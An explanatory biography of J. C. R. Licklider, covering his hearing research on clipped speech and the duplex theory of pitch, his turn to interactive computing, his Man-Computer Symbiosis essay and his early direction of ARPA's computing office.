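# J. C. R. Licklider: his career from hearing research to ARPA's computing program

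## Who was Licklider, and what did he discover about hearing?

Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider (1915–1990), known to colleagues as Lick, was an American psychologist who spent the first half of his career on psychoacoustics, the experimental study of how people hear sounds, and the second half on computers. Hearing researchers know him for experiments on how badly speech can be degraded before listeners can't make out the words, and for a theory of pitch that later theories still build on. Computer scientists know him for a 1960 essay on partnership between people and machines, and for the two years he spent running the Pentagon office that funded much of early American computer science. The dates below come from Fano's *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider* (1998), a memoir by an MIT colleague, and Kita's *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett*, an encyclopedia article.

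| Years | Post or degree |
|---|---|
| 1937–38 | Bachelor's and master's degrees, Washington University in St. Louis |
| 1941–42 | Research associate, Swarthmore College |
| 1942 | PhD in psychology, University of Rochester |
| 1942–50 | Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory, Harvard University; lecturer in psychology from 1946 |
| 1950–57 | Associate professor, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |
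| 1957–62 | Vice-president, Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), an acoustics firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts |
| 1962–64 | First director, Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), at the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) |
| 1964–66 | Consultant to the director of research, IBM |
| 1966–85 | MIT again; director of Project MAC, its ARPA-funded computing laboratory, 1968–70 |
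| 1974–75 | Second term as director of IPTO, during the MIT years |

When Licklider took up computers, most people who used them had no direct contact with the machine. Under batch processing, they handed in a program on a deck of cards or a tape, and operators ran the jobs one after another. In interactive computing, a person at a console gives commands and sees the results at once. This is expensive with only one user, because the computer stands idle while that user thinks. Time-sharing spreads the cost by switching one computer rapidly among several users, so that each can work with it interactively. Engineers of the 1950s also used the term for other kinds of scheduling, as Kita points out, but Licklider meant many people using one computer.

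### A doctorate on pitch

Licklider majored in psychology, mathematics and physics, and drew on all three in his work on hearing. His doctoral research at Rochester addressed a long-running dispute about how the nervous system registers a tone's frequency. According to the place theory, different frequencies shake different parts of the cochlea, the coiled organ of the inner ear, so pitch depends on which nerve fibres respond. According to the frequency theory, fibres fire in step with the sound, and pitch depends on the timing of their impulses.

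He played tones to animals and recorded the electrical activity of the cortex, measuring its strength, frequency and location. The location mattered because tones of different frequencies should excite different spots if the place theory holds all the way up to the brain. His dissertation covered the auditory cortex of the cat, and he published a short abstract on the monkey with Karl Kryter, a fellow graduate student. Fano infers that he had finished the research by 1941, because he then took a post at Swarthmore to work on a related topic. The war cut that work short, and he never went back to recording from brains. But he stayed interested in the dispute, and ten years later he proposed his own answer to it.

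### Speech over aircraft radio

During the war, Licklider did military research at Harvard's Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory, which the psychologist S. S. Stevens led. Radio communication with aircraft was poor because noise masked speech and the equipment distorted it. Licklider's job was to find out which kinds of noise and distortion made speech harder to understand. He measured intelligibility, the percentage of spoken words or syllables that listeners identify correctly. He also studied the effects of high altitude and radio static. A colleague, Walter Rosenblith, joked that Licklider had "stretched, clipped, tilted or even differentiated speech before listening to it". The work required a great deal of electronic equipment, much of which the laboratory had to design and build. Fano credits Licklider with being sceptical enough to check that a result came from the listener's ear and not from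 a quirk of the apparatus.

Clipping turned out to be the most interesting kind of damage. A radio transmitter can handle a signal only up to some maximum amplitude. Vowels are loud and consonants weak, so if an operator sets the level so that the vowels just fit, the consonants use little of the available range and are hard to hear over the noise. A peak clipper cuts off everything above a chosen level, and the operator can then turn up what remains. Craiger (1970), in *A Comparison of the Intelligibility of Compressed, Clipped, and Non-Limited...*, a dissertation that reviewed this research, cited measurements of the effect by Kryter and a colleague. Without clipping, consonants averaged 35 per cent of the most the transmitter could carry, known as full modulation. They averaged 70 per cent with 12 decibels of clipping, which cuts the peaks to a quarter of their height, and 95 per cent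 with 24 decibels.

Kryter, Licklider and Stevens then tested such signals on eight listeners, who heard monosyllabic words with between 0 and 24 decibels of clipping, with the peaks always kept below the transmitter's limit. Intelligibility rose with each increase in clipping, by as much as 50 per cent at 24 decibels, but sound quality fell. Listeners could barely detect 6 decibels of clipping, found 18 decibels "sharp" and "sandy", and rated 24 decibels as poor but usable when intelligibility mattered most.

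In a 1946 paper, Licklider had already asked how far speech could be clipped, leaving aside the transmitter's limits. He played monosyllables to experienced listeners and found that they still identified 96 per cent of the words after clipping had cut the signal to a tenth of its original amplitude. In the extreme case, called infinite peak clipping, the circuit discards the wave's size and keeps only its sign. If successive values of a speech wave are 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, −0.1 and −0.8, the output is +1, +1, +1, −1 and −1. The wave becomes a row of rectangles of equal height, which preserves only the original's zero crossings, the moments when it changes from positive to negative or back. Licklider found speech clipped this way "surprisingly intelligible".

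The intelligibility of clipped speech depended a good deal on the listener and the material. In 1948, Licklider, Dalbir Bindra and Irwin Pollack increased the clipping in steps of 10 decibels up to 100. Listeners scored 100 per cent on unclipped monosyllables, hardly less over the first 20 decibels of clipping, and about 72 per cent at 50 decibels. As Craiger notes, that curve came from one person who had heard a limited list of words many times. Two others, with harder material, did up to 20 per cent worse, and practice alone could add as much as 25 per cent. In a second 1948 paper, Licklider and Pollack found that repeated exposure to a small vocabulary raised scores for clipped speech from roughly two-thirds to over 90 per cent. They put the general range for infinitely clipped speech at 50 to 90 per cent, depending on the listener's skill and familiarity with the words.

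The more useful discovery in the same paper was that the intelligibility of clipped speech depends heavily on how the speech is treated before clipping. Differentiating a wave replaces it with its rate of change, which strengthens high frequencies relative to low ones by 6 decibels for each doubling of frequency. Integrating does the reverse. Neither operation alone made speech much harder to understand. But listeners identified as many as 95 per cent of the words when the speech passed through a differentiator before the clipper, and only about 15 to 24 per cent when it passed through an integrator first. A differentiated wave crosses zero wherever the original reaches a peak or a trough, so the clipper preserves the timing of those peaks and troughs instead of the original zero crossings.

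Later work suggests why that should help. The vocal tract has several resonances, called formants, whose frequencies distinguish one vowel from another. The first formant, the lowest, is usually also the strongest, so it tends to determine where an untreated speech wave crosses zero. Thomas removed the information about all formants but one before infinite clipping. Speech was highly intelligible when it kept only the second formant and virtually unintelligible when it kept only the first. Differentiation strengthens the second formant relative to the first, while integration weakens it.

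Fano concludes that zero crossings must contain most of the information a listener needs to understand speech. The scores support this for practised listeners in quiet conditions, though the result depends heavily on which version of the wave supplies the crossings. Clipping helps when noise enters the channel after the clipper, as it does between a transmitter and a receiver. But according to Craiger, military studies found that clipping reduced intelligibility when noise was already mixed with the speech. Within that limit, the discovery led to significant improvements in equipment, and Licklider received a patent for it.

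### Two ears, missing pieces and Wiener's circle

After the war Licklider could choose his own questions, and he used experiments with two earphones to look for parts of hearing that happen in the brain rather than the ear. In 1948 he played speech against white noise, a hiss with equal energy at all frequencies, and inverted the speech wave at one ear, so that its pressure there rose whenever it fell at the other. This raised intelligibility by as much as 25 per cent. Inverting the wave does not make the speech louder relative to the noise, and it does not help either ear alone, so the improvement must come from the part of the nervous system that compares the signals from the two ears.

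Binaural beats required the same reasoning. When two tones of slightly different frequency reach the same ear, they drift in and out of step and the sound throbs. Listeners can also hear a throb when each ear receives only one of the tones, even though the tones never mix in the air or the cochlea. Licklider and two co-authors measured the frequency limits of this effect in 1950, and he proposed a neural mechanism to explain it.

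That year he also published a study of interrupted speech with George Miller, a psychologist at the same laboratory who later followed him to MIT. They switched speech on and off at various rates, which removed whole stretches of time rather than the height of the wave, as clipping does. Listeners could follow much of it even with half the sound gone, if the interruptions came fast enough to let through a piece of every speech sound. Another of Licklider's 1950 papers combined the two kinds of damage, using waves that had only two levels and could change level only at fixed instants, which amounts to speech as a string of binary digits.

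This view of speech as a signal containing far more than the listener needs fitted the intellectual fashion in Cambridge. The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener had given the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and he led a weekly gathering of people from many disciplines. Fano describes Licklider as a diligent participant who learned there the statistical theory of communication that Wiener was developing. In March 1950 Licklider was a guest at the seventh of the Macy conferences, the New York meetings on cybernetics, where he spoke on ways to distort speech while leaving it intelligible. The Acoustical Society of America gave him its Biennial Award that spring. In July he moved to MIT, where he later built analog-computer models of hearing.

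### The duplex theory of pitch

Licklider's 1951 theory addressed the known puzzle of why people can hear a pitch at a frequency missing from the sound. Most musical and vocal sounds consist of a fundamental frequency and its harmonics, which are whole-number multiples of it, and people hear the pitch of the fundamental. If an experimenter removes the fundamental and leaves the harmonics, the pitch stays the same. For example, when tones of 600, 800 and 1,000 Hz play together, listeners hear a pitch of 200 Hz, although the sound has no energy at that frequency. A simple place theory cannot explain this, because nothing excites the part of the cochlea that responds to 200 Hz.

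Licklider's answer used autocorrelation, a tool from Wiener's theory. It measures how closely a signal x matches a copy of itself delayed by a time τ:

r(τ) = (1/T) ∫ x(t) x(t − τ) dt

The integral covers the most recent T seconds of sound. If the signal repeats every τ seconds, x(t) and x(t − τ) rise and fall together, their product is mostly positive, and r(τ) is large. If the delayed copy is out of step with the original, positive and negative products cancel. The delay at which r(τ) peaks therefore gives the period of the sound, and the predicted pitch is one divided by that period.

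For the three tones above, with equal strengths, r(τ) is proportional to

cos(2π·600τ) + cos(2π·800τ) + cos(2π·1000τ)

At a delay of 5 milliseconds, the first tone has completed exactly three cycles, the second four and the third five, so every cosine equals 1 and the sum reaches its maximum of 3. No shorter delay above zero gives this sum. At 1.25 milliseconds, for instance, the 800 Hz tone has completed one cycle, but the other two cosines are zero and the sum is only 1. The predicted pitch is therefore 1/0.005, or 200 Hz. The sum reaches 3 again at 10 milliseconds, 15 milliseconds and so on, so the theory also needs a rule for preferring the shortest of these delays.

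Licklider observed that the formula requires only three operations, delay, multiplication and averaging, and that nerve cells could carry out a rough version of each as the sound arrives. This made it a theory of hearing and not just a calculation. A chain of synapses, or a long, thin nerve fibre, delays an impulse. A neuron that fires only when two impulses arrive together multiplies them, because if an impulse counts as 1 and silence as 0, the product is 1 only when both inputs are active. A cell whose excitation builds up with each input and then leaks away keeps a running average.

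The theory is called "duplex" because it keeps both sides of the dispute from his doctorate. The cochlea first sorts the sound by place, and a bank of delays and coincidence detectors then analyses the timing of impulses from each place. Lyon writes in *Licklider Pitch*, a posting to a hearing-research mailing list, that Licklider added a dimension of autocorrelation delay to that of cochlear place. In the example, fibres that respond to 600 Hz tend to fire at intervals of 1.67, 3.33 and 5 milliseconds, those for 800 Hz at 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5, and those for 1,000 Hz at every whole millisecond. The shortest interval they all share is 5 milliseconds. In 1956 Licklider extended the scheme to a triplex theory, which added hearing with two ears. It used cross-correlation, the same calculation as autocorrelation except that it compares the signal from one ear with a delayed signal from the other.

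### Objections and present standing

Theories other than Licklider's can also explain the missing fundamental. A brain that knew only which places in the cochlea were active, at 600, 800 and 1,000 Hz, could work out that these are the third, fourth and fifth multiples of 200. *Pitch*, an MIT lecture outline (Cariani, 2009), lists such spectral-pattern theories as rivals to autocorrelation, along with residue theories, in which pitch comes from the combined vibration of high harmonics that the cochlea fails to separate. The cochlea fails to separate them because its filters get broader as frequency rises, yet a sound made only of such harmonics can still have a pitch, which favours timing. Loud sounds also favour timing, because the firing rates of most nerve fibres level off, which should blur the pattern of active places, but pitch stays just as clear.

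Timing theories have the opposite difficulty. A calculation based only on shared intervals does not obviously explain why pitch is much clearer when the sound includes low harmonics that the cochlea can separate. Nerve fibres also stop firing in time with a tone beyond a few thousand hertz, so the mechanism cannot work above that range. Finally, a pitch of 50 Hz requires a delay of 20 milliseconds, which is very long for a nerve circuit, and there is little evidence that the auditory system contains an orderly set of such delays.

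A finer test uses tones that are not exact multiples of the spacing between them. If the three tones are each raised by 40 Hz, to 640, 840 and 1,040 Hz, they are still 200 Hz apart, but the exact pattern repeats only every 25 milliseconds, which would mean a pitch of 40 Hz. Autocorrelation also gives a peak 97 per cent as high at about 4.77 milliseconds, which corresponds to a pitch near 210 Hz. Listeners do hear a small upward shift like this, which researchers call the first effect. The pitch they hear also departs slightly from the first effect, and this further shift is called the second effect. Slaney and Lyon, who turned the duplex theory into a pitch-detecting program, reproduced the first effect but not the second. They could see the right answer in the program's map of place against delay, and expected that a better method of reading the map would find it.

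The theory has lasted better as a general framework than as a description of the brain's circuitry. Researchers continued to develop models that estimate the period of a sound within each cochlear channel and then combine the estimates. They trace the idea to the 1951 paper, which the pitch researcher de Cheveigné (2013), in *Lickider 1951*, called "very interesting and influential". The documentation of Brian 2, a program for simulating networks of neurons, includes a version that anyone can run, in which simulated receptors send impulses through delay lines to 30 coincidence detectors tuned between 50 and 1,000 Hz. The weakest point in Licklider's proposal is still the assumption that the brain contains something like those delay lines.

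## How did a hearing researcher come to work on computers?

Licklider moved to MIT in 1950 to start a psychology section, which he hoped would grow into a department. Cold War projects soon took up much of his time. In an oral history, *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988), he said he loved MIT's summer studies, in which physicists, mathematicians and other specialists spent two or three months on one military problem. Project Hartwell, in 1950, dealt with undersea warfare and overseas transport. Licklider was the psychologist on Project Charles, an air defense study that reported in 1951 and needed, he recalled, "one psychologist and 20 physicists".

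Project Charles led MIT to set up Lincoln Laboratory, whose main task was a new air-defense system, later called SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment). A digital computer would combine reports from several radars, locate enemy bombers and work out how fighters could intercept them. People would still watch the situation and direct the fighters, so somebody had to decide what to show them and how they could respond. Licklider and a young engineer, Herbert Weiss, formed a group to work on this. About half its members were experimental psychologists and half were electrical engineers.

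Licklider recruited the psychologists from ten or so leading graduate schools. He gave candidates the Miller Analogies Test, which measures verbal reasoning, and hired anyone who scored 85 or better because he thought such a person would be "very good at something". According to *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett*, his Harvard colleague George Miller officially led the group and Licklider was a consultant, though Licklider remembered running it jointly. When the laboratory moved to the suburbs, they flipped a coin to decide who would go with it. Miller went and Licklider stayed on campus, though both men thought they had lost the toss.

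### What an air-defense controller needed to see

On an ordinary radar screen, an aircraft appears as a blip, a spot of light that brightens each time the beam sweeps past. One blip shows the aircraft's position but not its direction. Licklider's group wanted the equipment to save the picture from successive moments and join the blips into tracks. If the recent part of a track had a different colour from the older part, a controller could see which way the aircraft was flying. Hills and buildings also reflect radar, and their echoes, called ground clutter, can hide real targets. Clutter hardly changes from one sweep to the next, so a machine can recognise and remove it.

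Licklider estimated that display made up about 80 per cent of the problem and control the other 20. For control, another Lincoln group developed the light gun, which an operator pointed at a spot on the screen to tell the computer which aircraft he meant. The computer drew the spots one at a time, so it could identify the spot by when the gun's light sensor detected a flash. The light pen was a later version of the light gun.

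This work brought Licklider close to digital computers, but he did not learn to use one through it. In *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, Kita (2003) found that the psychology group worked with electrical engineers on data transmission and with Polaroid on graphics, but had almost no direct connection with the laboratory's digital computer projects.

### The limits of analog models

Licklider's own research gave him a stronger reason to learn. His experiments on speech as a string of binary digits made him want to create arbitrary patterns of bits and listen to them for at least a second, and preferably five or ten. Each bit needed a flip-flop, a two-state circuit that cost about $25. Even at a thousand bits per second, one second of sound would have required $25,000 worth of flip-flops. He couldn't afford that, but he could sneak into laboratories where people were building digital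 computers and program those instead. He thought this was how he first came to use one.

He also had a large collection of analog equipment, which he had used first to generate sounds and record listeners' responses, and then to model what the brain does with sound. An analog computer represents each quantity in a model by a voltage, and its circuits make the voltages affect one another as the equations require. The user sees the answer immediately and can turn a knob to change it. But a different model needs different connections, and often more equipment. Licklider concluded that he couldn't build the models he wanted this way. Fano attributes this to the equipment's inflexibility, which is a serious problem for someone still guessing at the right model.

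Wesley Clark, who designed computers at Lincoln Laboratory, showed Licklider a computer that a person could use directly, with a display screen and a light pen. Clark had built two such machines, the TX-0 and its more powerful successor, the TX-2. In Licklider's account, Clark lectured him about digital computing and urged him to spend a couple of hours a day at the TX-2. Clark told Kita that he only demonstrated the machine and let Licklider draw his own conclusions. Kita thinks the machine may have been the TX-0. Licklider got little time on the Lincoln machines and came away mostly with the conviction that he had to have one.

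Meanwhile, his psychology department was failing. He had research contracts, mostly from the Air Force, five doctoral students and a basement full of equipment, but he had not thought to tell the MIT faculty that he was starting a department. The group was already awarding PhDs when the dean found out and objected. MIT then consulted two or three eminent psychologists, who said the group was the nucleus of a very good department, and the administration prepared to make it official. By then Licklider had decided that he could not build a department and learn digital computing at the same time. Miller left for a post at Harvard, and the group began to break up. The encyclopedia article attributes the failure to a lack of administrative support, but by Licklider's account the administration was about to provide support when he lost interest.

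### Two computers at BBN

In 1957 Licklider joined BBN, which then had about 40 people, mostly acoustical consultants. Its founders were colleagues from MIT's acoustics laboratory. They agreed that he would start a psychoacoustics laboratory and that the firm would buy a digital computer, which he would master so that they could go into the software business.

BBN bought the cheapest machine it could find, the Librascope LGP-30, which kept its programs and data on a slow rotating magnetic drum and made frequent errors. Licklider learned to write programs on it, and he programmed it with a model that he had been running on an analog computer. The analog machine solved the problem 30 times a second and displayed the result while he adjusted the knobs. The LGP-30 took two and a half days to solve it once. He had to save intermediate results on paper tape so that an error would not ruin the whole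 run, but the tape was unreliable too.

In 1959 BBN received a prototype of the PDP-1, the kind of computer Licklider had wanted since his visits to Clark. It was made by Digital Equipment Corporation, a new company whose founders had worked on the TX-0, and had the same kind of screen for direct use. Licklider compared its power to that of a small Radio Shack computer of the 1980s, though with better graphics. He and his colleagues kept it running day and night. Programs were on paper tape, which people tended to throw away too soon, so he put seven bins in the computer room, one for each day of the week, and had each emptied only on its own day. Ray Nickerson, a BBN psychologist, recalls the bins in *More on Licklider*, a collection of colleagues' recollections.

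Nickerson also heard, from a source he no longer remembers, that Licklider first turned to computers to model how noise suppresses pain. A dentist had found that most patients felt less pain if they listened to music through earphones and switched to loud white noise when the pain began. Licklider built such a model, but found the digital computer too slow and the analog one too inflexible. He published this work around 1960, and by his own account he had decided to learn digital computing before he came to BBN, so the pain model probably explains his frustration with computers better than his interest in them.

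BBN's time-sharing system grew out of the same small group. Licklider had hired Edward Fredkin, a gifted young programmer, and two MIT researchers in artificial intelligence, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, as consultants. He credited McCarthy with much of the push for time-sharing. The PDP-1 had little computing power to share, and Licklider called the project more of an exercise. He remembered dividing the screen into quarters, one for each user. According to Kita, the system first served two people at teletypewriters and later five. They could use it only to write and debug programs, but it worked early enough that Minsky wrote a memo chiding his MIT colleagues for letting BBN get ahead.

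### "Truly SAGE", and who thought of time-sharing

Licklider had proposed something much larger in a typescript dated 20 August 1957, "The Truly SAGE System or Toward a Man–Machine System for Thinking". He wrote it for an Air Force study, but he wanted to help scientists and engineers. It described a set of "information centers", each with a large digital computer and an extensive memory, and telecommunication lines between the centers for related fields. Users would speak into microphones, write with a stylus on a large display surface, enter curves for the computer to compare with its own, or type. Kita notes that SAGE consoles already allowed all of this except speech. The main change was that each user would pursue a different problem, whereas SAGE's operators all served a single air-defense procedure.

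Licklider wrote in the typescript that a number of people would operate each computer "on a time-sharing basis". Thirty-one years later, he told Aspray and Norberg that the first person to write about time-sharing was probably "a young Britisher" at a UNESCO meeting in Paris, and that he had probably first heard of it there. He must have meant Christopher Strachey, who spoke on time-sharing at the UNESCO conference of June 1959. That was almost two years after the typescript, so Licklider's recollection is hard to reconcile with what he had written.

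The typescript is better evidence than Licklider's memory, because his dates in the interview are often a year or so late. He put Project Hartwell in 1951 and the Paris meeting in 1960. His 1960 essay cites four papers from the Paris conference, but not Strachey's. He may have taken the phrase from SAGE, where engineers used it for the way the program cycled through its tasks. Historians usually credit the idea to McCarthy, who set it out in an MIT memo in 1959. McCarthy could not remember whether he and Licklider had discussed it before September 1957. By August 1957, Licklider clearly had the idea of many people using one computer at once. The passages Kita quotes don't explain how to build such a system, so Licklider could still have learned something from Strachey's talk.

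### "Man-Computer Symbiosis"

Licklider's best-known essay also began as Air Force work. In 1958 he served on a committee that considered what people would do in future Air Force systems, and in November he reported on a topic its members called man-computer symbiosis. He rejected the idea of a machine that does everything. He also criticised SAGE as "too much a matter of men aiding the machine", because its designers had wanted it to be largely automatic and had added human operators to do whatever the computer turned out to be unable to do.

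In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) turned this into a general argument about thinking. He borrowed the word symbiosis from biology, where it means two unlike organisms living in close dependence. His example was the fig tree, which only one kind of insect can pollinate, and whose fruit feeds that insect's larvae. He wanted computers to help people while they were still working out what the problem was, whereas existing programs required the user to foresee every alternative. He also wanted answers fast enough to use. He asked readers to imagine directing a battle after formulating a problem today, seeing a programmer tomorrow, and waiting until next week for 47 seconds of calculation and a 20-foot sheet of numbers.

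To show that computers could improve thinking, Licklider needed to know what people do when they think. He could find no study of how scientists spend their working hours, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to keep track of his own. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. Once he had to compare six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting their results to a common form, and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He also found that he had been choosing problems largely by "clerical feasibility, not intellectual capability".

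Licklider claimed less for this study than Fano, who calls it a detailed and lengthy analysis. His only subject was himself, and he knew that the sample was inadequate. He dropped his original plan for detailed records because keeping them was becoming his main activity. He published no breakdown of the hours, and he already wanted a better computer when he was deciding what counted as preparation. The 85 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about scientists in general. The speech example is more convincing, because anyone who has compared other people's data will recognise it, and the work in it is plainly mechanical. Even if the figure is right, a computer that did all the preparation instantly would speed up the same work by a factor of at most about 6.7, because the other 15 per cent would take as long as before. Licklider's point about feasibility suggests a larger benefit that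 this calculation leaves out: people might attempt problems they would otherwise avoid.

In the partnership Licklider described, people would set goals, propose hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also deal with rare events that no programmer had planned for. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. It could also make simple evaluations of proposed actions when there was enough information for a formal statistical analysis. Licklider expected the two roles to overlap at times, for example when a person and a computer both recalled a relevant precedent.

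None of this was possible with the computers of 1960, and much of the essay is about what was missing. Licklider named five needs.

Licklider thought large computers would need time-sharing to make interactive use affordable. He also thought that in 10 or 15 years there might be "thinking centers" that combined a library with a shared computer, with a network of lines connecting them to one another and to their users. This repeated his Truly SAGE proposal.

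Storing even a good part of the technical literature in computer memory would have taken billions of bits and, at the prices of the time, billions of dollars. Licklider did not expect computers to hold all of it and thought books would remain in use. He hoped for cheap, compact memory that a computer could read but not erase.

**Memory organisation.** People remember things by name or by pattern, and a computer that searches its memory item by item is too slow to keep up with them. Licklider's example of a better method was Fredkin's "trie" memory. To store the word "man", the computer starts at a fixed table with one cell for each letter. The cell for M holds the address of a second table, in which the cell for A holds the address of a third, and so on, until a marker after N shows that the word is complete. To add "many", it follows the same path through M, A and N and then adds a step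 for Y. Words with the same beginning share storage, and looking up a word takes as many steps as it has letters. The method wastes space in a small memory but becomes efficient in a large one. Fredkin tested this in an eight-hour simulation at Lincoln Laboratory, which went well.

Licklider also saw a language problem: people give one another goals, but they had to give computers every step. He saw two possible solutions. Researchers could write programs that found their own route to a goal, which had so far worked only as a demonstration. Or they could build a stock of ready-made routines that a user called by name and combined like words. He thought the routines would come sooner and that researchers had neglected them.

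For input and output, most computers offered nothing better than an electric typewriter, and no display came close to the convenience of pencil and paper. Licklider wanted a desk surface on which a person and a computer could both draw and write, with the computer turning rough sketches into accurate graphs. He thought a team directing several vehicles would also need a shared wall display. He considered speech too, partly because a general could hardly leave his work to learn typing. Laboratories had already built machines that recognised spoken digits with 98 per cent accuracy, but he thought real conversation would need about 2,000 words. He wrote that several organisations would gladly undertake to build a recogniser with that vocabulary in five years.

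### An interim before the machines took over

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. In the essay he conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and noted that a program could already prove geometry theorems about as fast as Brooklyn high school students, with similar mistakes. But he expected a fairly long interim in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980, which Licklider calculated would leave five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500", he wrote, but he expected the period to be the most intellectually exciting in history. The study group's date was decades too early, as AI systems that could carry out long technical tasks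 largely on their own arrived only in the 2020s.

This was where he differed from Minsky and McCarthy. They were mainly interested in artificial intelligence, he told Aspray and Norberg, and saw interactive computing as a convenient way to write AI programs. For Licklider, the interim was long enough to make interactive computing the main goal. The disagreement was friendly. Minsky had attended his seminar at Harvard in the 1940s, and remembered that Licklider later built a machine that could recognise the word "watermelon" in any sentence, whoever spoke it. (Miller thought that the word was "butterfat".)

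Licklider supported research on artificial intelligence but disagreed with people who expected fully automatic command systems soon. Kita argues that Licklider used the term symbiosis to express his opposition to automation, which fits that disagreement but is too strong as a description of his view of AI. In "Truly SAGE" he had listed AI research among the steps towards his system, because people would find it easier to work with a machine that was partly like them. In 1961 he drafted a report that recommended Air Force money for both AI and man-computer symbiosis.

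### Libraries of the Future

The library study gave Licklider a chance to work out what a thinking center would contain. The Council on Library Resources, which the Ford Foundation had set up, chose him to lead a five-year project at BBN starting in November 1961. He left for ARPA less than a year later and supervised from a distance until the work ended in 1963. He dictated much of the final report, which MIT Press published in 1965 as *Libraries of the Future*.

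Licklider limited the study to documents that a computer could store without losing anything of value. He then needed an estimate of how much memory the world's libraries would fill. Three people tried to produce one and gave up before his former student John Senders succeeded. Instead of a library, Licklider proposed "procognitive systems", which would help people find, organise and use knowledge as well as fetch documents. A user would sit at a console connected to a layered network of time-shared computers, some of them specialised, and direct a search through the stored literature. As in the 1960 essay, he followed the vision with a research program, and the second half of the book reports the group's first steps.

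Those steps were small. The PDP-1's drum had room for three short technical articles. Senders remembered its capacity as 50 megabytes, but he was probably mistaken, since that would have held the text of hundreds of articles. Licklider and three younger colleagues, including Daniel Bobrow, used the machine to build a system for reading technical documents and following up their references. Senders also recalled programs that took data from the three stored documents, adjusted the scales and combined the data in one graph and one table. The same task had taken Licklider several hours in 1957, when he had six sets of speech data to compare.

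Licklider conceded that none of these prototypes was practical, but he built them early because his group estimated that the computing power a given sum could buy was doubling every two years. At that rate it would grow by a factor of 16 in eight years, so a researcher who wanted to see an idea in ordinary use by then should work on a machine 16 times as good as ordinary users could currently afford. About two years before his 1988 interview, Licklider visited Xerox's research center in Palo Alto and came across a group building such a system for studying documents. The group included Bobrow and had a copy of the old BBN paper.

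## What did he do as head of ARPA's computing office, 1962–64?

When Licklider arrived at ARPA in October 1962, its computing program consisted of one contract, with System Development Corporation (SDC), a nonprofit company in Santa Monica, California, that had written programs for SAGE. *The System Builders*, a history of SDC (Baum, 1981), traces the contract to a surplus computer. In April 1960 the Air Force cancelled its Super Combat Center project, which left one of the project's new computers, the Q-32, without a use. SDC proposed to use it for research on command and control, the military work of gathering information, making decisions and directing forces. The Defense Department bought the computer for ARPA, and it arrived in Santa Monica in July 1961.

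SDC began with simulated conflicts between the United States and the Soviet Union. In one experiment, researchers gave subjects computer aids for allocating forces, but the subjects first simplified the problem by intuition and never needed the aids. Licklider complained mainly that SDC ran the Q-32 as a batch processor and studied how to improve existing methods. But he admired one SDC project, a translucent desk onto which the computer projected text. An editor wrote proofreader's marks on it with a light pen, and the computer recognised them and changed the text. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that this was better than any editing he had seen with a mouse, although it worked only with the lights off, so the editor couldn't read the book.

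ARPA also had a November 1961 study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which recommended research on programming, problem solving and learning, reliable hardware, and better languages for communication between computers and their users. According to Kita, the study's long-term goal was automated command and control, and it never mentioned time-sharing, a priority Licklider brought with him to ARPA.

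### Winning over Ruina and Fubini

Jack Ruina, ARPA's director, needed someone to oversee the SDC contract and a small new program in behavioural science. He invited Licklider and Fred Frick, a psychologist at Lincoln Laboratory whom Licklider had known at Harvard. Both were interested, but neither wanted to leave his job, so Ruina asked Eugene Fubini, a senior Pentagon official, to persuade them. Licklider and Frick agreed that one of them should go and tossed a coin to decide which, as Licklider and Miller had done at Lincoln. Licklider took leave from BBN and soon decided not to return.

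In these talks Licklider argued that the problems of command and control were really problems of interaction between people and computers. He thought it ridiculous to base such systems on batch processing, which in his 1960 essay he had already called too slow for directing a battle. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* supports him with the case of a batch-processing computer that Strategic Air Command used to compile information from around the world. Staff had to punch each report onto cards, check it, correct it and check it again, so the data was about three days old when it reached the database. Much of it was useful for only a few hours. Intelligence officers went on using paper, grease pencils and filing cabinets, and the commanding general had to order each watch officer to submit at least two queries.

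Fubini and Ruina agreed with Licklider, though Fubini thought the National Security Agency already had interactive computing. Licklider checked and found only batch processing with a quick turnaround. He believed Ruina never felt sure the idea would work. ARPA was spending far more on research into how warheads re-enter the atmosphere, so $10 million or $15 million for computing was a small risk. Licklider later told Ruina he had enjoyed "a kind of benign neglect". According to Fano, Licklider took the job on the understanding that he could work mainly through university laboratories, without tying the research to a specific military use.

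The office took some time to get its lasting name. Pentagon officials thought of it as the command and control office, and Licklider said "interactive computing" to them whenever he could. Fano calls it the Office of Information Processing Techniques and Behavioral Sciences from October 1962, and writes that the second half of the title soon disappeared because behavioural scientists did not want the shared institute the Pentagon had in mind. But in April 1963 Licklider still signed *Topics for Discussion at the Forthcoming Meeting* (Licklider, 1963) as director of "Behavioral Sciences" and "Command & Control Research". By early 1964 the office had become Information Processing Techniques, or IPTO. He kept funding behavioural research even without the institute, including work on pain and nerve cells.

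### How the office gave out money

Soon after Licklider arrived, someone warned him that a government employee could not write proposals for people and had to respond to their suggestions. He got around this by using the surplus SAGE computers. There were four, and SDC had one. He visited laboratories and asked whether they wanted such a machine and what they would do with it. Nobody wanted one, but his questions led to conversations that produced proposals. He never sent out a general call for proposals.

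Licklider said he practically wrote some researchers' proposals himself, because a good researcher could not see why the Pentagon wanted milestones. He turned down ideas he could not judge. When one visitor proposed a mathematical technique for engineering, Licklider thought it was good but could not tell whether it was original, so he put the man in touch with people who had money for mathematics.

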